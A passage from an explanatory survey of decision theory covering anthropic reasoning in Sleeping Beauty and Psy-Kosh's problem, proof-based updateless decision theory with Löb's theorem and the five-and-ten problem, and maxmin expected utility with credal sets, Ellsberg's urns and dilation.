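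The other two principles extend the argument to cases where no earlier self can make a commitment. Suppose a machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, in identical rooms. *Irrelevant outside details* requires agents to make the same decisions in two problems with the same agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, however the problems arose. We can therefore imagine an original Beauty whom the machine copies, and use her plan. Armstrong defends this by supposing that Beauty has also forgotten everything that happened before Monday. She would have no reason to pay to get those memories back before deciding about the coupon.

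The case of selfish copies requires the last principle, *irrelevant inside details*. Selfish copies can be identical and still want different things, just as two people who both believe in "my country, right or wrong" want different things if they live in different countries. Under this principle, if two situations allow the same joint decisions, with the same utilities for each agent, the agents should decide alike in both. Suppose the machine creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White on heads, and both on tails. The table gives Beauty's utility if everyone buys at price x.

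| What Beauty cares about | Heads, only Beauty exists (probability 1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gains | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
| Average gains | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Herself, as this body | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Herself, as anyone with her psychology | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

In the last row, Beauty counts Snow White as herself when Snow White exists alone, but favours her own copy when both exist. So even two selfish agents can bet differently, depending on whom they count as themselves.

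Beauty may still have a correct belief about the coin. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, which defends combining self-locating probabilities with evidential decision theory (EDT), argues that such beliefs may rest on basic principles about evidence, without support from betting. It adds that the awkward results arise only under further conditions, notably that the agent cares about others in the same position. It also holds that an agent's beliefs should not depend on whether she is altruistic. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Armstrong has refuted halfers or thirders, but Armstrong can answer that Beauty doesn't need to know who is right in order to act.

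### The deciders who change their minds

Updating can lead to a bad policy even when every agent knows who it is. The LessWrong contributor Psy-Kosh devised a problem to show this, and Slepnev restates it in *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*. Ten people who want to raise money for a charity go into separate rooms, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, one of them is chosen at random to be a "decider", and on tails nine are. Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay".

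| Answers | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say nay | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 |

Beforehand, a plan to say yea is worth 0.5·100 + 0.5·1,000 = $550 and a plan to say nay is worth $700, so the ten agree on nay. One of them then learns she is a decider. This was nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so her probability for tails rises to 0.9. She now values yea at 0.9·1,000 + 0.1·100 = $910 and nay at $700, so she switches to yea. All the other deciders can reason the same way, and if they do, the group averages $550.

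Slepnev would not accept that UDT recommends nay without an explanation of what is wrong with the $910 figure. Most of his readers accepted the 0.9 probability of tails. One suggested that a decider on tails makes only a ninth of the decision, so she should divide the payoff there by nine. Yea is then worth 0.9·1,000/9 + 0.1·100 = $110 and nay 0.9·700/9 + 0.1·700 = $140, the same ratio as the original $550 to $700. Without this correction, she makes the same mistake as the evidential thirder with her coupons. She gives tails extra weight because it has more deciders, and then credits herself with what all nine of them achieve.

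Another way to find the error is to hold the other deciders' answers fixed. If the others say nay, her saying yea yields 0.1 · $100 = $10 on average, and her saying nay yields $700. If the others say yea, her saying yea yields $910 on average, and her saying nay yields $70. A decider who treats the others' answers as independent of hers will therefore give whichever answer she expects from them. She has no reason to abandon the agreement on nay, but she would also have no reason to abandon yea if everyone came to expect it.

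The problem also shows that giving up self-locating probabilities isn't enough. The decider's new probability for tails is an ordinary inference from an ordinary observation, yet she chooses badly if she acts on it. She has to choose her policy using the prior instead.

### A formal model of the problem

Benja Fallenstein's *simple updateless decision theory* (SUDT) is a small model built for problems like these. It uses UDT's formula but writes the outcome o(w, π) of a policy in a world separately from its utility u, so the best policy maximises

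Σ_w P(w) · u(o(w, π)).

The model also lists the situations in which someone may have to choose and the actions available in each. A situation includes everything the person knows or remembers at that point, so awakenings with the same information count as one situation, and a policy assigns the same action to all of them. In Sleeping Beauty there are two worlds and one situation, and o(w, π) records how many coupons Beauty buys. The model does not include a probability that today is Monday.

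Different people, however, are in different situations, so a policy in Psy-Kosh's problem gives each of the ten people an answer. SUDT can therefore also compare all the policies in which some people plan to say yea and others nay. The problem has twenty equally probable worlds, ten with a single decider and ten with a single non-decider. If one person plans to say yea and nine plan to say nay, for example, the expected donation is $355. Unanimous nay is better than every policy of this kind.

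In Fallenstein's own version of the problem, Omega tosses a coin with a 1/1,000 probability of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks a million people to choose between H and T. If it lands tails, Omega asks one of them at random. Humanity survives if the coin lands heads and everyone says H, or if it lands tails and the one person says T. A person who hears the question updates to odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads. Humanity survives with a probability of 1/1,000 if everyone acts on those odds and says H, but 999/1,000 if everyone ignores them and says T. Fallenstein accepts the updated odds as a belief about the coin and objects only to using them to calculate expected utility.

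SUDT and Armstrong's theory both keep the whole prior over worlds, including the bias of the coin and each person's chance of being the one Omega asks. If Beauty's probability for tails is p, her highest price is 2p/(1 + p) when gains add up and p when they don't. An agent with no idea what p is cannot calculate a price from either formula.

### Valuing what cannot happen

Savage recovered ordinary probabilities from a person's choices, but his method is hard to apply to Beauty's self-locating probabilities. It requires preferences over every way of assigning results to possibilities, including buying on Monday and refusing on Tuesday. Beauty can't follow that plan when she can't tell the two awakenings apart.

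Suppose two copies each choose A or B, and always choose alike. Their utility is 0 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B. If we also assign a utility of 0.5 to each mixed pair, in which one copy chooses A and the other B, the copies have equal weight and the agent has a probability of 1/2 of being either. If we instead assign 0.7 to the pair in which only the second copy chooses B and 0.3 to the pair in which only the first does, the agent has a probability of 0.7 of being the second copy and 0.3 of being the first. If both mixed pairs get 0, no probabilities fit. The agent's preferences about what can happen are the same in all three cases. Defenders of self-locating probabilities can reply that the mixed pairs have natural values when utility is a sum of local goods, such as the money won at each awakening. But there is no general rule for choosing values for the mixed pairs.

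Agents that drop self-locating probabilities avoid the mixed pairs but have a related problem. In Armstrong's table, the Beauty who cares only about her own body gives a utility of 0 to the world where only Snow White exists. Any other constant would lead to the same price, because her purchases don't affect that utility. But if her choice determined whether she came into existence, the constant could decide what she should choose, and it is hard to see how a selfish agent should set it. Selfishness is awkward for these theories in general. Each copy of a selfish person cares more about itself than about the others, so the copies can rank worlds differently, which they couldn't do if they shared one utility function over whole worlds.

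### Why the copies' choices go together

The price of 2/3 assumes that both awakenings make the same choice and that Beauty may reason from this. Armstrong calls such an assumption a *linking*, a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A causal decision theorist can object that this brings in evidential reasoning from the start. Armstrong replies that even causal theorists would want other agents, including their own future copies, to reason this way, and that selfish agents could regard it as a deal that benefits them all. This gives a causal theorist a reason to want the linking, but if she has made no commitment, she can still ask why she should act on it now.

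For agents that aren't identical, Armstrong requires a *self-confirming* linking, one that comes true if both agents believe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, which makes their belief true. If they believe they will choose differently, each defects, hoping the other will cooperate, so both defect and their belief is false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility given that linking. Armstrong leaves open how agents with different interests should divide the gains, which he regards as a matter for negotiation.

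### Can causal decision theorists reach the same policy?

Causal decision theorists who reject linkings could instead use self-locating probabilities to reach the policy that is best in advance. In Newcomb's problem, as in the counterfactual mugging, the agent may be the predictor's simulation. If she is, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million; if she is real, it costs her $1,000. If she thinks the two equally likely, the expected advantage of one-boxing is 0.5 · $1,000,000 − 0.5 · $1,000 = $499,500.

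Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate how far this works for causal decision theory (CDT). In one of their examples, a predictor is right 75% of the time. She may achieve this by tossing a coin. On heads she fills the box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and uses the simulation's choice as her prediction. The agent then chooses once on heads and twice on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. Halfers assign probability 1/4 to being the simulation, and thirders assign 1/3.

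The causal thirder and the causal halfer both take one box when the prize is $1 million, but they disagree when the prize, B, is between $2,000 and $3,000. Judged in advance, one-boxing is better by B/2 − 1,000, so it is the best policy when B exceeds $2,000. The causal thirder calculates its advantage as B/3 − 2,000/3, which is also positive when B exceeds $2,000. The causal halfer calculates it as B/4 − 750, and so takes both boxes unless B exceeds $3,000.

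To generalise the idea, Cooper and colleagues consider an environment with several "dependants", such as predictors or twins, whose probabilities of acting one way or another are functions of the agent's own. A thirder weights each state by the expected number of times it occurs. Their *generalised generalised thirding* multiplies this by a further weight ρ:

P(s) ∝ ρ(s) · E[number of times s occurs].

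The weight reflects how strongly the dependant in state s responds to a small change in the agent's policy. The agent also adjusts what she thinks her action would do there, since a dependant may not simply copy it. Cooper and colleagues prove that if these functions are differentiable, and a causal decision theorist with such beliefs expects to follow the policy that is best in advance, no single action looks better to her than following it.

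Dorothea may also accept worse policies. She plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who takes a drug that erases her memory and so has to choose twice. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Dorothea can treat this as if Theodora ran three simulations of her at each awakening, so she assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

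Her causal reasoning then permits three policies: never cooperating (expected utility about 2.08), cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 (about 1.68), and cooperating with a probability of about 0.88 (about 2.19). The last is the best of all possible policies, but the middle one is the worst. She can accept the middle one because slightly changing its probability of cooperating makes no difference to first order, so cooperating and defecting look equally good.

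The method fails for some problems in which a dependant's behaviour jumps as the agent's policy changes. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, a causal decision theorist cannot accept the policy that is uniquely best in advance, whatever reasonable self-locating beliefs she holds. By reasonable they mean, roughly, that she gives some probability to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a state that cannot occur.

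Even where the method works, the self-locating probabilities are not independent evidence for the policy. The weights come from the same functions that an agent would use to evaluate policies in advance, and infinitely many sets of weights would work. The agent also needs a prior over the initial states and must know the chances of everything that follows, so she can use the self-locating probabilities only if she could already calculate the best policy without them.

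## Agents that choose by proof instead of probability

An agent that knows exactly which world it is in does not need a prior over possible worlds. It may still not know what will happen in that world, because it has not worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Slepnev and Nesov replaced Dai's "mathematical intuition subroutine" with a search for proofs. Their agent tries to prove what each of its actions would lead to and takes the action with the best proven result. The LessWrong wiki lists this approach as *ambient decision theory*, and later papers call it *proof-based UDT*.

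### A world that calls the agent

Slepnev describes a simple agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). He treats a decision problem as two programs. One, world(), calculates a utility. The other, agent(), returns a number that stands for an action, and world() calls it wherever the agent's action matters. Neither program uses any randomness, and the agent can read the source code of both. If 1 means taking only the opaque box and 2 means taking both, Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor looks like this:

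```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if agent() == 1 else box1 + box2
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction and the second is the choice. They always agree, because they run the same program.

The agent can be uncertain only about what the code does. To find out, it uses a formal system such as *Peano arithmetic* (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express and prove facts about what programs return. It then goes through three steps:

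1. Search all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "agent() = a → world() = u", where the arrow means "if … then".
2. Pick the theorem with the highest u.
3. Return the a in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, two such theorems have short proofs. One is that if agent() returns 1, the opaque box holds the million and world() returns 1,000,000. The other is that if agent() returns 2, that box is empty and world() returns 1,000. Both proofs use only the code of world(), so the agent doesn't have to analyse itself to find them. If the agent finds no other such theorems, it returns 1 and gets the million.

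But the agent might find other proofs. It returns only one number, so one of the two premises is false, and in ordinary logic a conditional with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. If the agent returns 1, then "agent() = 2 → world() = 1,000,000,000" is true. But if the agent proved that statement, it would return 2 to get the high utility, making the premise true and the conclusion false. More generally, the agent returns the action in the theorem with the highest u, which makes that theorem's premise true. If the axioms are *sound*, meaning that they prove only true statements, the world then really does return u. Since the agent has a proof that one-boxing yields 1,000,000, it must get at least that much, and it can do so only by one-boxing.

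A proof that the agent returns 1 exists, because anyone could run the program and write down every step. Such a proof would have to record the whole search, so it would be longer than any proof the agent looks at. The agent can therefore consider both actions, although only one of them is possible.

### Copies and policies

The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are. If the predictor runs a different program that provably returns the same answer as agent(), a proof about the world can include that fact. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, count this as a major advantage over versions of UDT that represent the world as a diagram of causal and logical links. Someone drawing such a diagram must first recognise the agent's algorithm wherever it occurs, even if it is written in another programming language.

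Their own version of the agent chooses among policies. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the policies in order and returns the first one that PA proves will lead to that outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it returns the first policy on its list.

In one example, a researcher has an agent's source code and can release a computer virus. The virus will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million, and she releases it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. A causal decision theorist who finds that the virus is already out pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The proof-based agent first looks for a policy that it can prove leads to the best outcome, which is losing nothing. It finds such a proof for refusing, because the researcher would foresee the refusal and not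 release the virus. It therefore refuses, as UDT recommends.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) applies the method to a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Without assigning a probability to the copy's choice, the agent finds no proof that either action leads to 3, then proves that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. Causal decision theorists instead suppose that the copy cooperates with some probability p. They value cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, so they defect for every p.

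### Five and ten

Slepnev's first agent depends on the length limit. If the limit is too low, the agent may miss the proof that favours its best action, and the problem description doesn't specify how high the limit should be. Without a limit, the agent can never be sure that it has seen every proof, so it needs another rule for when to stop. If it stops once it has one theorem for each action, one of those theorems may be a conditional that is true only because its premise is false.

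Fallenstein was the first to notice the danger, and the usual illustration is a choice between five dollars and ten:

```
def world():
    return 5 if agent() == five else 10
```

*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how an agent that knows this code could still take the five. The agent has a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof of a statement stops only if there is one, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether PA proves the statement. For each action, the agent checks possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action yields. Suppose that it checks 5 first for taking the five, and 0 first for taking the ten.

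The trouble comes from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if PA proves □C → C, where □C means "C is provable in PA", then PA proves C. PA can therefore prove □C → C only for statements that it proves anyway, even though □C → C means only that PA can be trusted about C. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* warns against reading the theorem as the plain implication (□C → C) → C, and asks readers to find the mistake in an argument that does so and concludes that 2 = 1.

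Now let C be the statement that the agent takes the five, and suppose that PA proves it.

1. PA then also proves that the agent does not take the ten.
2. A false premise implies anything, so PA proves that if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0.
3. The agent asks about 0 first for the ten, so it records 0 for the ten. It records 5 for the five.
4. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five.

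So if C is provable, C is true. PA can prove this too, because the order of the agent's questions is part of its code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves C without assuming that C is provable. The agent finds that the ten is worth 0 and takes the five. The statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0" is true because the agent never takes the ten, so the agent has not made a logical mistake.

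Benson-Tilsen works out what such an agent does for any order of questions. In this problem, with ties going to the ten, it takes the five exactly when the first value it asks about for the ten is lower than both 5 and the first value it asks about for the five. If it had asked about 0 first for both actions, it would have taken the ten. The world is the same either way, so the choice depends on the order of the questions, which is unrelated to what the actions are worth.

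Slepnev gives another example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). The agent receives a proof from a separate program, and if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. Let X be the statement that action 1 yields 5 and every other action yields at most 5. The separate program searches only for a proof of X. If it finds one, the agent takes action 1, and X is then true because the claim about other actions has a false premise. So X is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent therefore receives a valid proof of X, takes action 1, and gets 5 instead of 10.

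This could also happen by accident. Suppose world() runs a long calculation before it pays the 10. The natural proof that the 10 is available has to include the steps of that calculation, but the spurious proof can leave them out. An agent that looks for short proofs first may then find the spurious one. So an agent needs to do more than check that its proofs are valid.

### Playing chicken with the universe

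Nesov's remedy was a rule that he put as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev uses it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), where the agent uses the oracle to learn what a formal system S, such as PA, can prove:

1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action a, take a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u such that S proves "agent() = a → world() = u". If some action has no such u, give up.
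3. Take the action with the highest u.

The first step is known as playing chicken with the universe. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose again that S proves the agent takes the five. S then also proves that the agent does not take the ten, so the agent takes the ten. A proof in S that the agent takes the five therefore no longer implies that it does, so the argument from Löb's theorem no longer works.

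If S is sound, the agent never uses the first step, because it would then take an action that S had proved it would not take, and S would have proved something false. But the step still limits what S can prove. Suppose S proved that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem yields 42. S also proves that one-boxing yields 1,000,000, and the world cannot return both, so S would prove that the agent does not take one box. The first step would then make the agent take one box, which is impossible if S is sound. Each action therefore has only one provable utility, the one that follows from the code of world(), and the agent takes one box.

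S cannot prove what the agent chooses, even though the choice is fully determined. The reasoning above can't be carried out within S, because it relies on S being sound. Tracing the program step by step within S also fails, because S would have to prove the oracle's report that certain proofs don't exist. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that S lacks a proof of something would also prove that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

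Slepnev used this to show that if S is sound and proves a utility for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest provable utility and receives that utility. This optimality is relative to S, because an action's real payoff does not count if S cannot derive it. One reader suggested giving a utility of 0 to actions for which S proves no utility, so that the agent would not have to give up. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was reluctant to call the resulting choice optimal. He pointed out that actions without a provable utility are common in games whose players are in asymmetrical positions.

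Soares and Fallenstein's agent, which goes through outcomes from best to worst, gets a similar guarantee without a separate first step. If PA proved that the agent does not choose some policy, it would also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome of all. The agent would then choose either that policy, which would make PA unsound, or another that provably leads to the same outcome. So it always gets the best outcome that PA can prove attainable.

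Agents of this kind have a stronger guarantee when the outcome provably depends only on which action they take, not on how they choose it. For any such problem, adding suitable true axioms to PA lets the agent find the best action. The axioms used to prove this list what each action leads to, so the agent still has to get that information from somewhere. Once it has the information, it will use it correctly, unlike the agent in the five-and-ten problem.

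Benson-Tilsen's analysis of agents that know their own search order also suggests that some form of the rule is unavoidable. When utilities have no upper limit, the only order that guarantees the best choice in every such problem starts by checking, for each action, whether PA proves that the action yields a made-up value higher than any number. PA can prove this only if it can prove that the agent does not take the action, so checking for it first amounts to playing chicken.

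He was still not satisfied with the rule, because the agent appears to sabotage its self-knowledge. He also did not know whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

### When a provable conditional is the wrong one

The rule blocks conditionals that S derives from a proof that the agent won't act. It does not say in general when "if the agent did a, it would get u" is a fact about the world and when it is an accident of logic. One proposal is to compare lengths of proofs. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who has worked on logical uncertainty, conjectured roughly that a conditional is genuine if its proof is much shorter than any proof that its premise is false. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* answers him with the following pair of programs:

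```
def world():
    if agent() == 1:
        return 10 if PA is consistent else 0
    return 5

def agent():
    if PA proves "agent() = 1 → world() = 10":
        return 1
    return 2
```

Suppose the agent returns 1. It does so only if PA proves that action 1 leads to 10. PA then also proves that this proof exists, and therefore that the agent returns 1 and the world returns 10. But the world returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the world returns 0. This argument can be formalised in PA, so PA proves that action 1 leads to 0.

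The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. But PA is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, so the code for action 1 would have returned 10. The proof that action 1 leads to 0 is short, while PA has no proof of any length that the agent does not take action 1. By Garrabrant's criterion, the conditional "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" should therefore be genuine, but intuitively it is wrong. The chicken rule does not help, because it applies only when there is a proof that the agent does not take an action.

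Another suggestion was to assume the agent has a small chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. This works in Newcomb's problem if the same random errors affect both the prediction and the choice. If the errors are independent, the agent is asking what would happen if its choice differed from the prediction, which is the question a causal decision theorist asks. In a prisoner's dilemma between copies, the copies would likewise have to make the same random errors, which is hard to justify.

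Soares and Fallenstein examine the difficulty from outside the agent by asking what their method recommends for a program that always returns "Low", in a world where "High" pays 3, "Med" pays 2 and "Low" pays 1. PA proves that this program never returns "Med", so it also proves that returning "Med" would lead to 3. If the method checks "Med" before "High", it recommends "Med". The guarantee covers only an agent that applies the method to itself, because only such an agent can make a false premise true by acting on it. One could object that a program with a constant output has no choice to make, but Soares and Fallenstein ask how complicated a program must be before it counts as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify.

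### Chance, evidence and other reasoners

These agents also need to know a great deal. A halting oracle cannot exist as a physical device. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to build something that makes it. Slepnev's original agent, with its length limit, could run on an ordinary computer, but it would be far too slow even for Newcomb's problem.

The more serious restriction for an agent without a prior is that it must know the world's exact program. It uses observations only to select which part of its policy to carry out, so they cannot correct the program if it is wrong. Chance is also a problem. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right only 99% of the time, PA cannot prove that taking one box leads to a million, or that it leads to nothing. Soares and Fallenstein's agent may then find no proof for either policy and return the first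 on its list.

The world program can include chances if its author turns them into weights. For the counterfactual mugging, let agent() return what the agent does when Omega asks for the $100:

```
def world():
    heads = 10000 if agent() == pay else 0
    tails = -100 if agent() == pay else 0
    return 0.5 * heads + 0.5 * tails
```

The agent proves that paying leads to 4,950 and refusing leads to 0, so it pays. But the programmer supplied the usual prior by writing the 0.5 weights into the program. If the program instead returned the two payoffs unweighted, the agent could prove which pair of payoffs each policy leads to, but it would still need a way to rank the pairs.

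An agent that uses probabilities where it has no proof can choose badly. Suppose it assigns a probability to each conditional of the form "if I take a, I get u" and maximises expected utility. A reader of Slepnev's first post gave an example in which action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5, but the agent is 99% confident that action 1 yields 1 and that action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 2. Both conditionals are then true, the first because its premise is false, so even a test that rewards confidence in true statements would not reveal the error.

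If the agent instead conditions on taking an action, it has the same trouble with actions of probability 0 as an evidential decision theorist. Benson-Tilsen considers having the agent immediately take any action that has probability 0, but in the framework he discusses, this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

Proof-based agents have further trouble when other agents reason about them. If the others also search for proofs, PA may be too weak to establish what any action leads to. Knowing more can even be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each gets that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. The person doesn't know the details of UDT but has heard that such agents are excellent predictors, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes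 1. Agent Simulates Predictor involves a similar disadvantage. Another problem is what an agent should do in a counterfactual mugging about a mathematical fact once it has proved the fact.

Soares and Fallenstein call the proof-based version of UDT extremely powerful but still unsatisfactory. They doubt that the logical consequences of "the agent takes a" are the right measure of what would happen if it did. If a deterministic program does not take a, supposing that it does means supposing a contradiction, and they ask which laws of logic to give up in that case and how this would affect other programs. They are not sure that these questions have answers or even make sense. They still expect further research to make progress, perhaps through a better theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty. Such a theory would bring back probabilities for mathematical facts that the agent has not yet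 proved.

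## Choosing by the worst case over a set of probabilities

An agent may be able to prove what each policy leads to in every possible world and still have no idea which world is real. Decision theorists call a choice with known payoffs and no probabilities a *decision under ignorance*, and they have proposed several conflicting rules for making one.

### Three rules that disagree

Suppose the grower has moved to a country whose weather she knows nothing about. Barley is still worth 100 in a wet year and 20 in a dry one, but rye is now worth only 50 in either. She could also plant oats.

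| Crop | Wet year | Dry year | Worst result | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barley | 100 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Oats | 80 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 55 |
| Rye | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

*Maximin*, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, picks the option whose worst case is best, which here is rye. *Minimax regret* picks the crop with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much less a crop earns than the best crop for that year's weather. Barley earns 20 in a dry year when rye would have earned 50, a regret of 30. Oats never fall short by more than 20, so this rule picks oats. *Equal weighting* gives every possible world the same probability and picks barley.

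Each rule has a well-known fault. Maximin ignores everything except the worst case. If barley were worth a million in a wet year and 49 in a dry one, the farmer would still have to plant rye under maximin.

Minimax regret can change the choice between two options when another becomes available. Suppose the farmer can now also plant millet, which is worth 90 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. The largest regrets are now 70 for barley, 60 for oats, 50 for rye and 100 for millet. Adding millet makes her switch from oats to rye, even though she won't plant millet.

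With equal weighting, the choice depends on how she divides the possibilities. If she counts calm dry years and windy dry years as two worlds, a wet year has a probability of only one third. Barley and oats then average about 47, so she plants rye, even though wind affects none of the crops.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that gives weight h to an option's best case and 1 − h to its worst. Barley then scores 20 + 80h and rye scores 50, so the grower plants barley if h exceeds 3/8. In *Taking risks and picking posteriors*, Pettigrew extends the rule by spreading the weights over all of an option's cases, ranked from best to worst. These weights express an attitude to risk. They are not probabilities of worlds, since h applies to wet years when the grower evaluates barley but to dry years when she evaluates millet.

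### Credal sets

Most agents know something about the probabilities, but not enough to name a single one. The grower might learn that the probability of a wet year is between 0.4 and 0.7. A *credal set* represents this kind of belief as a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, published in 1989, analyse a rule for choosing with such a set. The agent calculates the expected utility of each option under every distribution in the set, keeps the lowest figure, and picks the option for which this figure is highest. In symbols, it chooses the option f that achieves

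max_f min_{P ∈ C} E_P[u(f)],

where C is the credal set, u is the utility function and E_P is the expected value under P.

For the grower, barley's lowest expected utility is 0.4·100 + 0.6·20 = 52, while oats and rye both have 50, so she plants barley. If the lower bound were 0.3, the figures would be 44 for barley, 45 for oats and 50 for rye, and she would plant rye. The rule is equivalent to maximizing expected utility when the set contains only one distribution, and to maximin when it contains every distribution.

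The worst distribution can differ from one option to another. The worst one for barley has the fewest wet years, while the worst one for millet has the most. The rule can therefore lead to choices that no single prior would produce.

### Ellsberg's urns

Many people seem to make such choices. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described several examples in 1961. Futility Closet's *The Ellsberg Paradox* (2016) gives a version with two urns of 100 balls. Urn 1 holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and urn 2 holds black and white balls in an unknown ratio. You choose an urn, bet on a colour and draw one ball, and you win $100 if the ball is that colour.

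Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer urn 1 to urn 2 for either colour. Suppose someone with these preferences gives black a probability q in urn 2. She prefers to bet on black in urn 1, so q must be less than 0.5. She also prefers to bet on white in urn 1, so 1 − q must be less than 0.5, which means q must be greater than 0.5. No value of q satisfies both conditions. Her attitude to risk cannot explain her preferences either, because every bet pays $100 or nothing.

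A credal set can explain it. Suppose the bettor allows q to be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and that dollars stand for utility.

| Bet | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white from urn 1 | $50 | $50 |
| Black from urn 2 | $40 | $60 |
| White from urn 2 | $40 | $60 |

She judges each bet by its lowest value, so she prefers urn 1 whichever colour she bets on. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that nobody could infer meaningful probabilities from choices like these, even approximately. But he thought the choices were deliberate and orderly, not simply mistakes.

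One objection is that the bettor could toss a fair coin to choose her colour for urn 2. She would then win with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so she has no reason to avoid it. Under the maxmin rule, the coin toss is indeed worth $50, more than either colour on its own. This preference for the coin toss violates the independence axiom, under which a mixture of two equally good bets is no better than either.

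Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore replace independence with two weaker requirements. First, mixing two options with a third that gives the same result in every world never reverses the preference between them. Second, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either, which they call *uncertainty aversion*. They prove that an agent satisfies these requirements, along with standard ones such as transitivity and continuity, if and only if it follows the maxmin rule for some utility function and some credal set. The credal set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all options.

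The coin toss also creates a problem for an updateful bettor. Once the coin selects black, she holds a bet that she values at only $40, so she would pay for another toss, like the buyer of the opaque box who kept paying for a new mixture of fruit.

### Learning that makes the agent less certain

To learn from an observation, an agent with a credal set can update every distribution in the set. This sometimes leaves the agent knowing less than before. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is 1/2. After the agent sees the first toss, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever way the first toss lands. Statisticians call this effect *dilation*.

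In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014), the statistician Peter Grünwald and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern show how dilation affects decisions. Their example uses two abstract variables, but it also fits a doctor they describe in *When Ignorance is Bliss*. Suppose the doctor knows that two thirds of patients with certain symptoms have flu and one third have tuberculosis. She then learns whether her patient lives in the north or the south of the city. Tuberculosis may be more common in one half, but she doesn't know which or by how much. Her credal set contains every joint distribution of address and disease in which flu has probability 2/3. She wants to minimise the probability of a wrong diagnosis.

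| Policy | Worst probability of error, judged in advance | Worst probability of error, judged after learning the address |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose flu | 1/3 | 1 |
| Diagnose tuberculosis | 2/3 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Before she asks for the address, the best policy is to diagnose flu wherever the patient lives. But once she learns that the patient lives in the north, her set allows any probability of flu from 0 to 1, so she prefers to toss a coin. She would do the same for a patient from the south, and she can foresee this before she asks.

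Her mistake, if it is one, is to guard against a different possibility in each case. She guards against everyone in the north having tuberculosis when the patient is northern, and against everyone in the south having it when the patient is southern. Either could be true, but not both, because two thirds of the patients have flu.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld noticed that an agent who decides this way will pay to avoid free information. The doctor expects to be wrong half the time if she learns the address and a third of the time if she doesn't, so she would pay up to a sixth of the cost of a wrong diagnosis not to learn it.

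### Two games against a bookmaker

Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict by imagining a bookmaker who picks a distribution from the agent's set and wins whatever the agent loses. In one game, the bookmaker picks first, then chance produces the observation and the agent acts. In the other, the bookmaker picks after seeing the observation.

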